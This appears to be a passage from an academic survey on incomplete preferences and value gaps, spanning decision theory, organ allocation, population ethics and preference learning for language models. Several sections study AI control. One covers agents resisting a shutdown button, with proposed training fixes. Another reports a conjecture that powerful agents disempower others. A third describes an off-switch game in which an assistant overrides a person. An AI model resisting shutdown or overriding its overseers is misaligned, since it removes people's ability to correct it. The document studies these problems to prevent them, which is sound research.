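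Bales and colleagues reject this result. They propose Competitiveness, the principle that an action is permissible if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. The left box passes this test. They also criticise Hare's argument from reasons. Suppose the boxes contain clothing vouchers for two shops, one for suits and one for casual clothes. The right box also has a dollar, and if the coin lands heads, a suit is added to each box. On heads, the left box would hold the casual voucher and a suit, a combination you want far more than anything else. If we count the items separately, each box offers a chance of each voucher and a chance of a suit, and only the right one offers a dollar. But you should take the left box, because the combinations matter. This is a fair objection to adding up separate reasons. It doesn't apply to the averages, which are based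 on the value of each combination as a whole and also favour the left box in this case.

Their other objection is that prospectism requires taking the dollar only if the odds are even. If a die determines the contents, so that the right box has a one in six chance of holding A and a five in six chance of holding B, prospectism permits either box. Bales and colleagues find this strange, since in the one-box case you should take the dollar whatever the odds. But we should expect this difference, because with uneven odds, choosing the right box is largely a way of choosing B over A, and a dollar isn't enough to settle that choice.

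### What is expected value for?

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, gives a deeper argument for permitting either box. In her example, you want to give money either to a meal programme for homeless people or to an arts programme in a poor school, and the two donations are on a par. One programme's office is to the east and the other's is to the west, but you can't remember which is which. As you get into your car, you see a man walking east with a heavy suitcase, and you could give him a lift.

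Under Schoenfield's principle, LINK, if you are certain that neither of two options will bring about more value than the other, you are not required to choose one over the other. You are certain of that here, because a lift for a traveller isn't enough to make one donation better than the other, so you may drive west. She defends LINK by arguing that we use expected value because we often don't know which action will produce the most value. She says a theory has an "expected-value fetish" if it requires an action that we already know won't produce more value than the alternative.

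Many people feel that you should go east. Schoenfield suggests that this may be because driving west can reveal a bad character without being wrong, or because we are used to cases where, for all we know, one option is better, and in those cases taking the extra benefit makes sense.

Schoenfield's argument is strongest if the donations form a true gap. If it is merely vague which is better, LINK doesn't obviously apply. At a weight of 0.4 in the organ version, one box is better than the other by more than a point, but you don't know which. The same is true at nearly every other weight. So on each way of making "better" precise, you face an ordinary gamble, and the dollar settles the choice. Schoenfield anticipates this reply and asks how it could be definitely true that you ought to go east when you are certain that neither option is definitely better. This is less puzzling if each precise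 version of "better" supports going east for the usual reason. Those who accept the vagueness view can therefore justify taking the dollar this way, but Raz and Chang would need a further argument.

Doody defends prospectism against one argument for Competitiveness. The argument appeals to the familiar principle that an action is permissible if its result is always at least as good as the alternatives'. Doody replies that when two actions are equally good in every state of the world, nothing that matters to a rational agent distinguishes them, but that this isn't true of two results that form a gap. He thinks prospectism faces a worse problem when there is also a one in a thousand chance that both boxes contain A and the dollar is in the left one. The left box is then never worse than the right box and might be better. Prospectism still requires the right box, because the dollar is almost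 certainly there. Doody finds it implausible that choosing the left box would be irrational. In *Hard Choices Made Harder* he proves that no decision theory for such agents can satisfy a handful of plausible constraints all at once.

Whether the added dollar must decide the choice depends on how the two boxes compare without it. If they are equally good, because each offers the same chances of the same things, the dollar must break the tie. It need not do so if neither box is better and they are not equally good, as is the case with their contents. Treating the boxes as equally good is more natural when the coin is fair, because swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" would turn one box into the other. Someone who compares the boxes one state at a time will object that this swap changes what is being compared.

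The disagreement also affects the argument against gaps in *Share the Sugar*. Tarsney and colleagues assume that a lottery producing either two improved artists or two bankers is better for each person than one that always produces one ordinary artist and one banker. For the person who would be the banker in the second lottery if the coin landed heads, the choice on heads is between an improved artist's life and a banker's, and on tails between a banker's life and an ordinary artist's. Both comparisons are gaps. Anyone who thinks she may leave the dollar in Hare's case can therefore deny that the lottery with the improved artists is better for her, which blocks the argument at an earlier point than rejecting Negative Dominance does. Negative Dominance itself doesn't support leaving the dollar, because one possible result of taking the right box, A with a dollar, is better than one possible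 result of taking the left, A alone.

### A faulty Pareto principle

Hedden, in *Parity and Pareto* (2024), thinks a single error lies behind several of these arguments. Under Strong Pareto, as applied to people, a plan is better if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Many well-known writers replace "at least as good" with "not worse". This makes no difference unless the rankings have gaps, in which case it produces a stronger principle, which Hedden calls Super-Strong Pareto and which implies that "better than" can form a cycle.

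An example with three people and three possible lives, A+, A and B, can show how an agent can choose rationally without a complete ranking. A+ is slightly better than A, while B is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as either of them.

| | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | A+ | B | A |
| Plan Y | A | A+ | B |
| Plan Z | B | A | A+ |

Plan X is better than Y for the first person and not worse for the other two, so Super-Strong Pareto implies that X is better than Y. By the same reasoning, Y is better than Z because of the second person, and Z is better than X because of the third. It follows by transitivity that each plan is better than itself, which is absurd. Strong Pareto avoids this cycle because it requires the better plan to be at least as good for everyone, and B is not at least as good as A+ or A.

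If we replace the three people with three equally likely states of the world, the table describes three gambles. The principle that you must choose what is never worse and sometimes better then requires choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, although all three gambles offer the same chances of the same things. Bales and colleagues regard a principle of this kind as at least as plausible as ordinary dominance reasoning, and present Competitiveness as the simpler idea behind it. The cycle of requirements doesn't refute Competitiveness or Schoenfield's LINK, which only concern what is permitted. But it shows that "never worse" is a poor substitute for "at least as good", and it weakens the case for leaving the dollar.

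Hedden explains that the stronger principle, Super-Strong Pareto, fails because it treats gaps, where neither option is better and the two aren't equal, like ties. An improvement for one person makes a plan better when everything else is equal, but people who believe in gaps deny that it must do so when there is a gap. They say, for example, that adding ten dollars doesn't make music better than law. Hedden argues that Broome's collapsing argument depends on the same reasoning and so begs the question against anyone who accepts parity.

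### Will advanced AI systems have complete preferences?

Some people who work on AI safety argue that if gaps in its preferences leave an agent open to money pumps, sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have no gaps and will act as if they were maximising a single utility function. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem shows this. The existing theorems show that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if its preferences satisfy certain axioms, including completeness. The claim that agents must satisfy those axioms rests on money-pump arguments, whose substantive assumptions may be false. An agent that never takes an option worse than one it has turned down is safe from the money pumps for completeness, even if Gustafsson's objection to its attention to the past is sound. Adam Bales, who co-proposed Competitiveness, has also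 argued that an AI system can avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences would gain by committing itself in advance to certain trades, and that enough of these commitments would amount to a complete ranking. Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. It has mushroom, and might be able to trade that for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. If it declines either trade, it misses the pepperoni, which it prefers to the mushroom it started with. Thornley replies that an agent that foresees both trades will make them without any commitment, to get the pepperoni, and can still lack a preference about anchovy wherever no such sequence is available. Sami Petersen has given formal conditions under which an agent with incomplete preferences and foresight never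 follows a plan that is worse than another available to it.

So gaps in a ranking need not be a weakness that a capable agent would want to remove. We can't tell from money-pump arguments whether training removes them anyway, because that is an empirical question.

Thornley wants to leave some gaps in an agent's preferences on purpose. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the result that motivates him, which concerns agents that someone may deactivate by pressing a button. He assumes, among other things, that an agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that it plans by working backwards from later choices. Under these assumptions, an agent will prevent the shutdown if it expects to satisfy its preferences better by running, and will cause the shutdown if it expects to satisfy them better by being shut down. He proposes training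 agents that have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, but have ordinary preferences between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time.

Indifference between a short run and a long one would not be enough to keep the agent from resisting the shutdown button, because any small improvement to the long run would make the agent prefer it. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between the two runs, it still has no preference after a small improvement. Thornley needs this to hold for large improvements as well.

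A gap is not enough by itself, because the agent also needs a suitable decision rule. Suppose the agent could give up something small to make a long run more likely. Doing so is best on a weighting that strongly favours long runs, so the rule that permits whatever is best under some weighting would let the agent resist shutdown. The rule that permits whatever is unbeaten would too. Thornley therefore also requires that the agent not give anything up to shift probability between outcomes it doesn't rank. Developers would have to train this disposition, since a gap doesn't guarantee it.

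In 2024 Thornley and several colleagues tested a training method on simple agents in small grid worlds. The agents could collect coins and affect how long they ran before shutdown. The reward for a run shrank if an agent kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length at random while still collecting coins effectively within each length. This shows that a reward signal can produce the intended pattern of choice, at least in a very simple setting. It doesn't show that the agents had gaps in their preferences, because an indifferent agent might also choose at random. To tell the two apart, we would need to make one length of run a little less rewarding and see whether the agent still sometimes chooses it, which is a version of the small-improvement test.

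## Do very complex choices given to AI systems have a best answer?

An agent can choose sensibly even if its ranking of options has gaps, but how often it encounters those gaps matters. People increasingly want AI systems to handle choices with dozens of competing goals, and a simple argument suggests that the more goals a choice involves, the less likely it is to have a best answer.

Suppose two options differ on n dimensions, and each is equally likely to be better on any dimension, independently of the other dimensions. The chance that one of them is better on every dimension is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, or 2¹⁻ⁿ. That is 50% for two dimensions, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. A larger set of options is also unlikely to have a clear winner. If we draw 100 options at random and discard any that another option beats on every dimension, about five remain on average when there are two dimensions, and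 more than 90 remain when there are ten.

This calculation exaggerates the problem, because an option can be better overall without being better on every dimension. If we raise rule A's score on lives from 10 to 14, A scores higher overall than rule B at every admissible weight (8.0 to 7.8 at 0.4, and 11.0 to 6.9 at 0.7), although B is still much fairer.

Weights help less when they leave more freedom. Suppose the difference between two options on each dimension follows the same bell curve, centred on zero. With two dimensions and weights between 0.4 and 0.7, only about 18% of random pairs form a gap, although each option wins on one dimension in 50% of pairs. Now suppose there are more dimensions with equal standard weights, and each weight could reasonably be up to a quarter higher or lower, independently of the others.

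| Dimensions | Each option wins on something | The pair forms a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 16% |
| 5 | 94% | 31% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 45% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Gaps are less common than the first calculation suggests, but they still become more common as dimensions are added. An option is better at every admissible weighting only if its net lead is more than a quarter of the sum of the absolute differences. That sum grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the net lead grows only with the square root of that number because wins and losses partly cancel.

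The result depends on each weight being able to vary independently. If the only open question is how much a group of health measures should count against a group of fairness measures, doubling the number of measures in both groups leaves the share of gaps unchanged. Gaps become more common as the number of tradeoffs we cannot settle grows, and that number may be much smaller than the number of things we measure.

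The dimensions of real choices are also rarely independent or equally important, which can make options easier to compare. A well-run hospital may have fewer deaths, shorter waits and lower costs than a badly run one. If one plan would cause a famine and another would not, forty small differences in convenience don't matter. But a system that searches through many options and discards the obviously bad ones is left with options that are each better in some ways and worse in others. The pairs it has to compare are therefore harder than random pairs.

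### How far should a donated liver travel?

When someone dies and donates a liver, the sickest patient who could use it may be far away. Sending livers further gives patients in different regions more equal access, but takes longer and costs more. In *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues compared ways of making this tradeoff in the United States, using records of patients and donated livers from 2010 and 2011. They simulated seven kinds of distribution scheme, some based on districts and others on circles around the donor's hospital.

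One scheme first serves the most urgent patients within 600 nautical miles. It then ranks everyone else in the country by

score = medical urgency − λ × distance from the donor's hospital.

The number λ is how many points of urgency a patient loses for each mile of distance. Suppose one patient has an urgency score of 30 and is 500 miles away, while another has a score of 24 and is 100 miles away. If λ is 0.01, they score 25 and 23, so the sicker patient gets the first offer. If λ is 0.02, they score 20 and 22, so the nearer patient gets it. Once someone has fixed λ, a computer can rank every patient immediately, but no one can tell from the ranking whether λ was hard to choose.

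According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025), the liver study covered hundreds of configurations and recorded deaths, transport distances and regional differences in access for each. Some configurations were dominated, meaning that another did at least as well on every outcome and better on at least one. The rest formed a frontier, along which any gain on one outcome requires a loss on another. Bertsimas and colleagues left the choice among the frontier configurations to the policy community.

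A frontier doesn't show that the ranking has gaps, because options that are each better in some respect can still be comparable overall, as a slice of cake and preventing a massacre are. A frontier may also contain a best option. Suppose the transplant authority discovers a rule F that scores 9 on lives and 8 on fairness. Rule A still saves more lives and B is still fairer, so all three rules are on the frontier. But F's total is 8.4 when lives have a weight of 0.4 and 8.7 when they have a weight of 0.7. These totals are higher than A's and B's at both ends of the range, so F's total is also higher at every weight in between. F is best because the frontier bends sharply there. Moving from F to A gains one point on lives but loses four on fairness, and moving to B gains one on fairness but loses three on lives.

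Policymakers used a bend of this kind to choose a rule for allocating donated lungs. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues helped design the policy, which took effect in the United States in March 2023, and they describe the work in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*. The policy ranks patients by a weighted score with six parts, including medical urgency, expected survival after a transplant and "placement efficiency", which favours patients near the donor. The team drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, simulated each one 20 times and recorded 47 outcomes.

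The 47 outcomes all depend on six weights that must add up to one, so only five can vary freely, and many of the outcomes overlap. If the outcomes were independent, one of two random policies would practically never win on all of them. When the team plotted deaths on the waiting list against median transport distance, sending lungs farther brought less additional benefit once the weight on placement efficiency had fallen to about 10%. The pattern was similar for transport cost and the share of organs flown, and the committee in charge chose a weight of 10%.

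A gradual bend is less decisive than rule F, because someone still has to decide how many extra miles are worth travelling to prevent a death. The lung curve also assumed earlier value judgments, namely that being under 18 should have a weight of 20% and that urgency and survival after a transplant should count equally. The new policy still illustrates how an option can seem clearly better without being better on every dimension. Simulations projected fewer deaths on the waiting list than under the old policy, although the median lung would travel further and patients aged 65 or over would receive fewer transplants.

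If the frontier is smooth and a range of exchange rates is admissible, a whole stretch of policies along it will usually remain, none of them best. This may not matter, because two policies with almost the same λ can form a gap in the set-of-weights model even though hardly any patient would notice the difference. The gap is serious only if the two ends of the stretch differ a lot in who lives and who dies. Policymakers have not settled the matter for livers. The minutes of the national network's liver committee, OPTN (2025), record that the government told the network to pause, but not abandon, its work on weighted scores of this kind.

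Some apparent tradeoffs between values are really the result of poor prediction. Bertsimas and colleagues also tested a machine-learning score that estimates each patient's chance of dying or leaving the waiting list within three months. In simulations of the district system then in use, ranking patients by this score instead of the standard one led to 418 fewer deaths a year on average. *Beyond generic principles* reports that systematic reviews consistently find machine-learning models more accurate than the classical scores. We can welcome such gains without deciding how much weight to give a mile of distance, but better estimates of who will die don't determine what λ should be.

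### Choices that affect who will exist

Some choices also change which people are born, and how many, even in the near future. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points out that a system allocating doctors' time, laboratory tests and money would have to trade off people's life span, quality of life and fertility, whether or not its designers noticed.

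One approach is to choose a critical level of lifetime welfare, k. Adding a person makes the world better if their welfare is above k and worse if it is below. A population's value is the sum of everyone's welfare, minus k for each person. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson allow a range of critical levels, and count one population as better only if it has the higher value at every level in the range. Broome uses a similar range but says that the critical level, which he calls the neutral level, is vague.

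Suppose the range runs from 0, where a life is neutral for the person who lives it, to 10.

| Population | Value if k = 0 | Value if k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people with welfare 50 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 people with welfare 1 | 10,000 | −90,000 |
| 3,000 people with welfare 5 | 15,000 | −15,000 |
| 100 people with welfare −100 | −10,000 | −11,000 |

The first two populations form a gap, so we avoid the repugnant result that the larger one, whose lives are barely worth living, is better. But the last two also form a gap, because at the top of the range 100 lives of torment come out better than 3,000 lives worth living.

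In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Gustaf Arrhenius objects that such gaps are "greedy", a word he takes from Broome. A population of excellent lives may be hard to compare with a somewhat larger population of poor ones, but it is much harder to believe that the two stay incomparable however many poor lives we add. The tormented lives are also surely worse than the modestly good ones. Arrhenius argues that treating the critical level as vague doesn't help, because we still could not say that the tormented lives are definitely worse.

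Unlike the gap between the organ rules, these gaps can persist however large the differences become. When we raised A's score on lives to 14, A became better, because saving more lives counts in a rule's favour at every admissible weight. In the population case, an extra life with a welfare of 5 makes things better if k is 0 and worse if k is 10, so adding more such lives widens the disagreement. A large difference settles a comparison only if we know which direction is an improvement. The population case has only two dimensions, numbers and welfare, so even a simple choice can have a gap that larger differences don't close.

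Arrhenius thinks that anyone who claims that some populations cannot be ranked against each other should explain why. He finds it plausible that we sometimes cannot weigh welfare against another value, such as liberty. We might also be unable to rank two lives if one has more joy and friendship and the other has more important achievements, or to weigh many small gains against a few great losses. But none of these would make a life of torment incomparable with a flourishing one, and the difficulty of weighing small gains should disappear once there are enough of them. It seems reasonable to expect a similar explanation from anyone who says that a complex choice given to an AI system has no best answer. They should be able to name the values that cannot be weighed against each other.

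Eckersley argues against giving an AI system one complete objective. The argument starts from proofs that no complete ranking of populations satisfies certain attractive principles. One of Arrhenius's theorems uses four such principles. Let H be a population whose members all have the same very high welfare.

1. Some such H is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large.
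2. Suppose we make everyone in H better off and add many lives barely worth living. The result, M, is at least as good as H.
3. If we have added enough people, a population L of the same size as M is at least as good as M, even though everyone in L has the same welfare, only slightly higher than that of the people we added.
4. If everyone in L becomes slightly better off, the resulting population, L+, is better than L.

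The last three principles and transitivity imply that L+ is better than H. But the lives in L+ are still barely worth living, so the first principle implies that H is at least as good as L+.

Eckersley suggests letting the objective leave some pairs unranked, and proves that it must do so for at least two. If only H and L+ were unranked, the other three principles would still imply that L+ is better than H, which would rank the pair. Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 100%, and at least one principle has a 25% or greater chance of being violated. With a cycle of n comparisons, at least one has a chance of 1/n or more of being violated. Eckersley argues that learning an objective from human feedback doesn't avoid the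 difficulty if the result is still a complete ranking.

These theorems do not prove that there are gaps. They are consistent with one of the principles being false, and some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion for this reason. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI system when people are so uncertain and divided about it. That is a good practical reason for caution, but people can be uncertain and divided about a ranking that has no gaps. His two proposals leave open whether there are gaps, since the first leaves pairs unranked and the second allows for a correct complete ranking that we don't know.

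Introducing gaps also doesn't satisfy the original principles. The first requires H to be at least as good as L+, and it isn't if they form a gap. Eckersley calls this "uncertain satisfaction", whereas Arrhenius counts the same result as a violation when he discusses Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's theory. A system that treats H and L+ as unranked avoids ranking L+ above H, but it still gives up the claim that H is at least as good as L+, which seemed true.

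Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective will nearly always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those that threaten a wide range of goals. The conjecture would have to specify a decision rule, because a gap in an agent's value ranking doesn't by itself determine what the agent does.

### Ignorance or a gap?

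Humans may be unable to tell which of two policies is better because they don't know what the policies would do, or because there are too many considerations to keep in mind. This can happen even if the value ranking has no gaps. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes choices that are hard because we lack knowledge from choices that may have no right answer, such as how to allocate scarce medical resources in a pandemic. To tell them apart, he asks whether the choice would still be difficult if we knew everything relevant, including what matters and how much.

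Goodman follows Chang in thinking that hard choices are not always due to ignorance. Someone who has tasted both lemon sorbet and apple pie knows how much she likes each, yet may still be unable to rank them. This is a good argument, but only where the chooser has authority over what is being compared, as she does over her own tastes. A panel of experts doesn't have that authority over policies for allocating donor livers, so when it can't rank two of them, we don't know whether a better panel could.

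The small-improvement test can help if we first give the judge a complete list of what each policy would do and stipulate that it is correct. Otherwise, a judge who hesitates between two real policies may only be wondering which forecast to trust. For example, Papalexopoulos and colleagues projected that the new lung policy would prevent 62 deaths on the waiting list each year, while independent simulations gave a figure of 87.

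If the judge still can't rank the policies, we improve one of them slightly in a way nobody disputes, such as one fewer death with everything else unchanged. We increase the improvement until the judge calls that policy better. We also make the policy worse until the judge calls it worse, which gives us the whole range of versions that the judge can't rank against the other policy. We then repeat the test with judges who are better informed about the values at stake and see whether this range shrinks.

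In the organ example, suppose A's fairness score stays at 4 while its score on lives varies. A judge who admits weights on lives from 0.4 to 0.7 can't rank A against B when A's lives score is between about 8.1 and 13.5. If further reflection narrows the weights to between 0.5 and 0.6, that range shrinks to between about 9.3 and 11. A judge who settles on exactly 0.6 can compare the rules at every score, since they tie at about 9.33 and any higher score makes A better.

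An epistemicist predicts that a judge who knew enough would reach that point, unless some of the necessary knowledge is impossible to obtain. Parity theorists and vagueness theorists predict that the range would eventually stop shrinking, but they disagree about what the judge should then say.

| View | Range left unranked, for a much better-informed judge | "A is better" | "One is better or they are equally good" |
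|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism, if the ignorance can be cured | Shrinks to nothing | The judge knows whether it is true | True |
| Epistemicism, if it cannot | Stops shrinking | True or false, but the judge can't tell which | True |
| Parity | Stops shrinking | False | False |
| Vagueness | Stops shrinking | Neither true nor false | True |

The test can therefore distinguish curable ignorance from everything else. It can't refute an epistemicist such as Schulz, who holds that even the best possible judge would leave some policies unranked. To distinguish the last three views, we would have to ask judges what they believe as well as what they choose, and their answers might only reflect which theory they accept. Someone deciding whether to pay for another year of research on λ may not need to distinguish them, because on all three views the research won't yield a single correct value.

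A range that doesn't shrink at first is weak evidence of a gap. Judges who learn more about a policy often find considerations they had overlooked and now have to weigh, so the range could grow for some time before it shrinks, even if there is a single right answer. A judge might also refuse to rank the policies because choosing who will die feels wrong, as someone might when asked which of two patients should get a kidney.

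An advanced AI system used as the better-informed judge could weigh far more considerations than any panel, but its ranking will have no gaps from the start if its developers have trained it to give each policy a single score. Wang argues more generally that agents designed as optimisers cannot identify such gaps. Agreement between several such systems would not show that there is a best answer either, since they may have learned similar weights from similar data. The test would be informative only if the system could leave a pair of policies unranked and had not been trained either to do so or to avoid doing so in the cases at issue.

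## What does preference learning make of pairs that a person cannot rank?

Developers usually teach a language model what people want by showing people pairs of its answers and asking which is better. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), they usually learn a reward from these comparisons and then adjust the model so that its answers receive higher rewards. The reward is a single number, so it ranks all the answers, even if the people who made the comparisons could not rank some of them.

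### From comparisons to one number

The procedure starts with a person picking the better of two answers to a prompt. After many such picks, developers train a reward model, usually a neural network, to score answers so that the picked ones tend to score higher than the rejected ones. They then train the language model to write answers with high scores, while penalising it for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

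The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the picks with the numbers. It is the dominant approach, according to *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026). If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal rewards give a 50% chance of picking A, a lead of 1 for A gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The difference in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds of picking A. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model assumes each item has a hidden strength, which people's picks reflect with some noise. Developers look for the rewards that make the recorded picks most probable.

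Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, does without a separate reward model. When training does use a reward model, the ideal language model after the final step gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the penalty for change. The reward therefore equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the original one, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model on the picks directly. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, point out that the original method requires a clear winner in every pair. DPO still gives each answer a single number, but computes it from the language model's own probabilities.

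This procedure assumes completeness in two places. First, the question is often a forced choice, so the person must pick one of the two answers and cannot say "neither" or "I cannot rank them". Second, the reward ranks every pair of answers, so the assumption would remain even if people were allowed to give those responses.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defends the Bradley-Terry model as deliberately minimal, with no claim that human values are literally scalar. This is a fair defence of a statistical tool, but the last step of training maximises the model's number, whatever its inventors meant it to represent.

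### What a single reward requires

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the assumption. The "reward hypothesis" holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences this is true of. They consider preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. Three of their five axioms are familiar: completeness, transitivity and independence (mixing in a third lottery doesn't change which of two is preferred). The other two are:

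- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when each step can be given a reward and a discount factor such that the expected total of discounted rewards ranks the lotteries correctly. The first four are the classical axioms of expected utility. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, ensures that the reward can depend on the latest step alone. This axiom matters for an agent that acts over time, and much less for a reward model that scores a finished answer as a whole.

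Because the theorem holds in both directions, no reward function can exactly represent a goal that leaves some pairs unranked. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals that allow neither incomparability nor incommensurability.

The transplant authority from our earlier example satisfies transitivity and independence, because the ranking under each of its admissible weights does. So we cannot dismiss its incompleteness as general confusion. Like Aumann's utility function, a single reward could still agree with all of the authority's clear judgments. The problem is that the reward also ranks the pairs the authority leaves open, and a reward model has to learn those rankings from something other than the clear judgments.

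### A forced choice between two organ rules

Suppose a member of the authority compares draft rules that a language model has written, and must pick one each time. She thinks any weight on lives from 0.4 to 0.7 is reasonable. Each time she answers, one weight in that range comes to mind, with all of them equally likely.

Rule A scores 10 on lives and 4 on fairness, rule B scores 6 and 9, and the improved rule A+ scores 10.5 and 4. A beats B on 48% of the range of weights described earlier, and A+ beats B on 58%, so the person picks A over B 48% of the time and A+ over B 58% of the time. She picks A+ over A every time.

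The exact odds are 13 to 14 for A against B, and 11 to 8 for A+ against B. The Bradley-Terry model turns them into differences in reward:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(13/14) ≈ −0.07

r(A+) − r(B) = ln(11/8) ≈ 0.32

Subtracting the first from the second gives r(A+) − r(A) ≈ 0.39. The predicted chance that she picks A+ over A is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(−0.39)), or about 60%, but the true chance is 100%.

We could also fit the model to all three comparisons, with equal numbers of each. The error then spreads to every pair.

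| Comparison | Her picks | Model fitted to the first two | Model fitted to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 48% | 48% | 33% |
| A+ over B | 58% | 58% | 73% |
| A+ over A | 100% | 60% | 85% |

The model treats how often a person picks an option as a measure of how much better that option is. If her ranking is incomplete, the frequency instead measures the share of admissible weights that favour the option. She picks a tiny improvement 100% of the time if every weight favours it, while her picks can split close to 50/50 when the choice involves a huge tradeoff.

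A different curve would not fix this. Suppose a new rule scores about 10.09 on lives and 4 on fairness. She picks it over B exactly half the time, so any method that explains her picks with one score per option must score the new rule and B equally. A+ should then beat the new rule as often as A+ beats B, which is 58% of the time. But she always prefers A+ to the new rule. This repeats the small-improvement test with frequencies in place of judgments.

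A mixture of rankings can reproduce all three of her figures, which a single score cannot. The figures follow if she uses the ranking A+, A, B on 48% of occasions, A+, B, A on 10%, and B, A+, A on 42%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this approach to language models' own choices and finds that a mixture of rankings often predicts new choices better than a single ranking does. A good fit doesn't by itself show that anyone's ranking has gaps, because the mixture would fit equally well if three groups of people each had one fixed ranking.

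The final step of training then magnifies the small leads. In the formula that Chen and colleagues use, the odds of picking the first of two answers are raised to the power 1/β, and the ideal model multiplies the original ratio of the answers' probabilities by the result. They set β to 0.1 in one of their experiments, which makes the power 10. If a language model was at first equally likely to propose A+ and B, it would end up proposing A+ about 24 times as often, since (11/8)¹⁰ is about 24. This difference comes from a 58% majority, which depended on which weights happened to come to mind. If she had thought of low weights more often, B would have won, even though she would have found the same weights reasonable.

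Proposing A+ is not a mistake, since she may choose either rule. Many choices between gapped options are like this, and a system that picks one option does little harm if the stakes are low. The harm is greater when someone relies on the system to learn whether the choice is open.

### Why a torn person looks careless

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that forced choices can also weaken human supervision. They extend an earlier model, the off-switch game. An assistant has learned from a person's choices and aims only to maximise her utility. It has found an option that might improve on the status quo, and it can adopt it at once, do nothing, or defer to her. If it defers, she either lets it go ahead or preserves the status quo by switching it off.

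The analysis begins with a person who has a single utility function. If she always chooses correctly, the assistant loses nothing by deferring to her. If her choices are noisy, deferring can still be worthwhile for an assistant that is unsure what she wants, because her answer carries information. But an assistant that is certain what she wants never does best by deferring to a noisy person, since she will sometimes block an action that it is sure would make her better off.

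The next step concerns a rational person with two utilities, such as lives and fairness. When she must choose between options that she cannot rank, she combines the utilities with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the weight follows a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1, and that it is tightly bunched around its mean t. If x leads y by Δ₁ on the first utility and by Δ₂ on the second, their Lemma 4 gives

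P(x over y) ≈ Φ( (tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and τ is the spread of the weight. The top of the fraction is x's average lead. The bottom plays the role of noise, and it grows with the size of the tradeoff. To someone who assumes a single utility, she therefore looks like a person who makes mistakes, and makes more of them on harder tradeoffs.

The formula fits the organ rules well, even though we drew the weights evenly from 0.4 to 0.7. That spread has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.087. Between A and B, the leads are 4 on lives and −5 on fairness, so the noise is 9 times 0.087. Between A+ and A, they are 0.5 and 0, so the noise is 0.5 times 0.087. The formula predicts that she picks A over B 47% of the time, A+ over B 61%, and A+ over A practically always. The Bradley-Terry model misses this pattern because it gives every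 pair the same noise.

Now suppose that rule A is in force and an assistant is certain that her weight is 0.55. It values A at 7.30 and B at 7.35. If it defers to her, it expects her to keep A 48% of the time, for an average of about 7.33. By its own estimate, it does better to adopt B without asking. It overrides her over a 0.05-point lead that exists only because it averaged weights she had not decided between.

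Whether an assistant defers to a person depends a lot on how certain it is about that person's utility. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 assistants that each learned from 30 noisy choices. Assistants with only a best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, but those that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Each simulated person had a single utility function, so the simulation tests the claim about uncertainty but not the one about gaps in a person's ranking.

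The result changes if the person can answer "incomparable". The assistant then learns both utilities, and counts one action as better than another only if it scores higher on both. The person keeps the status quo unless a new option scores higher on both. Benavoli and colleagues prove (Proposition 5) that no action is better than deferring to a rational person, whether or not the assistant is uncertain.

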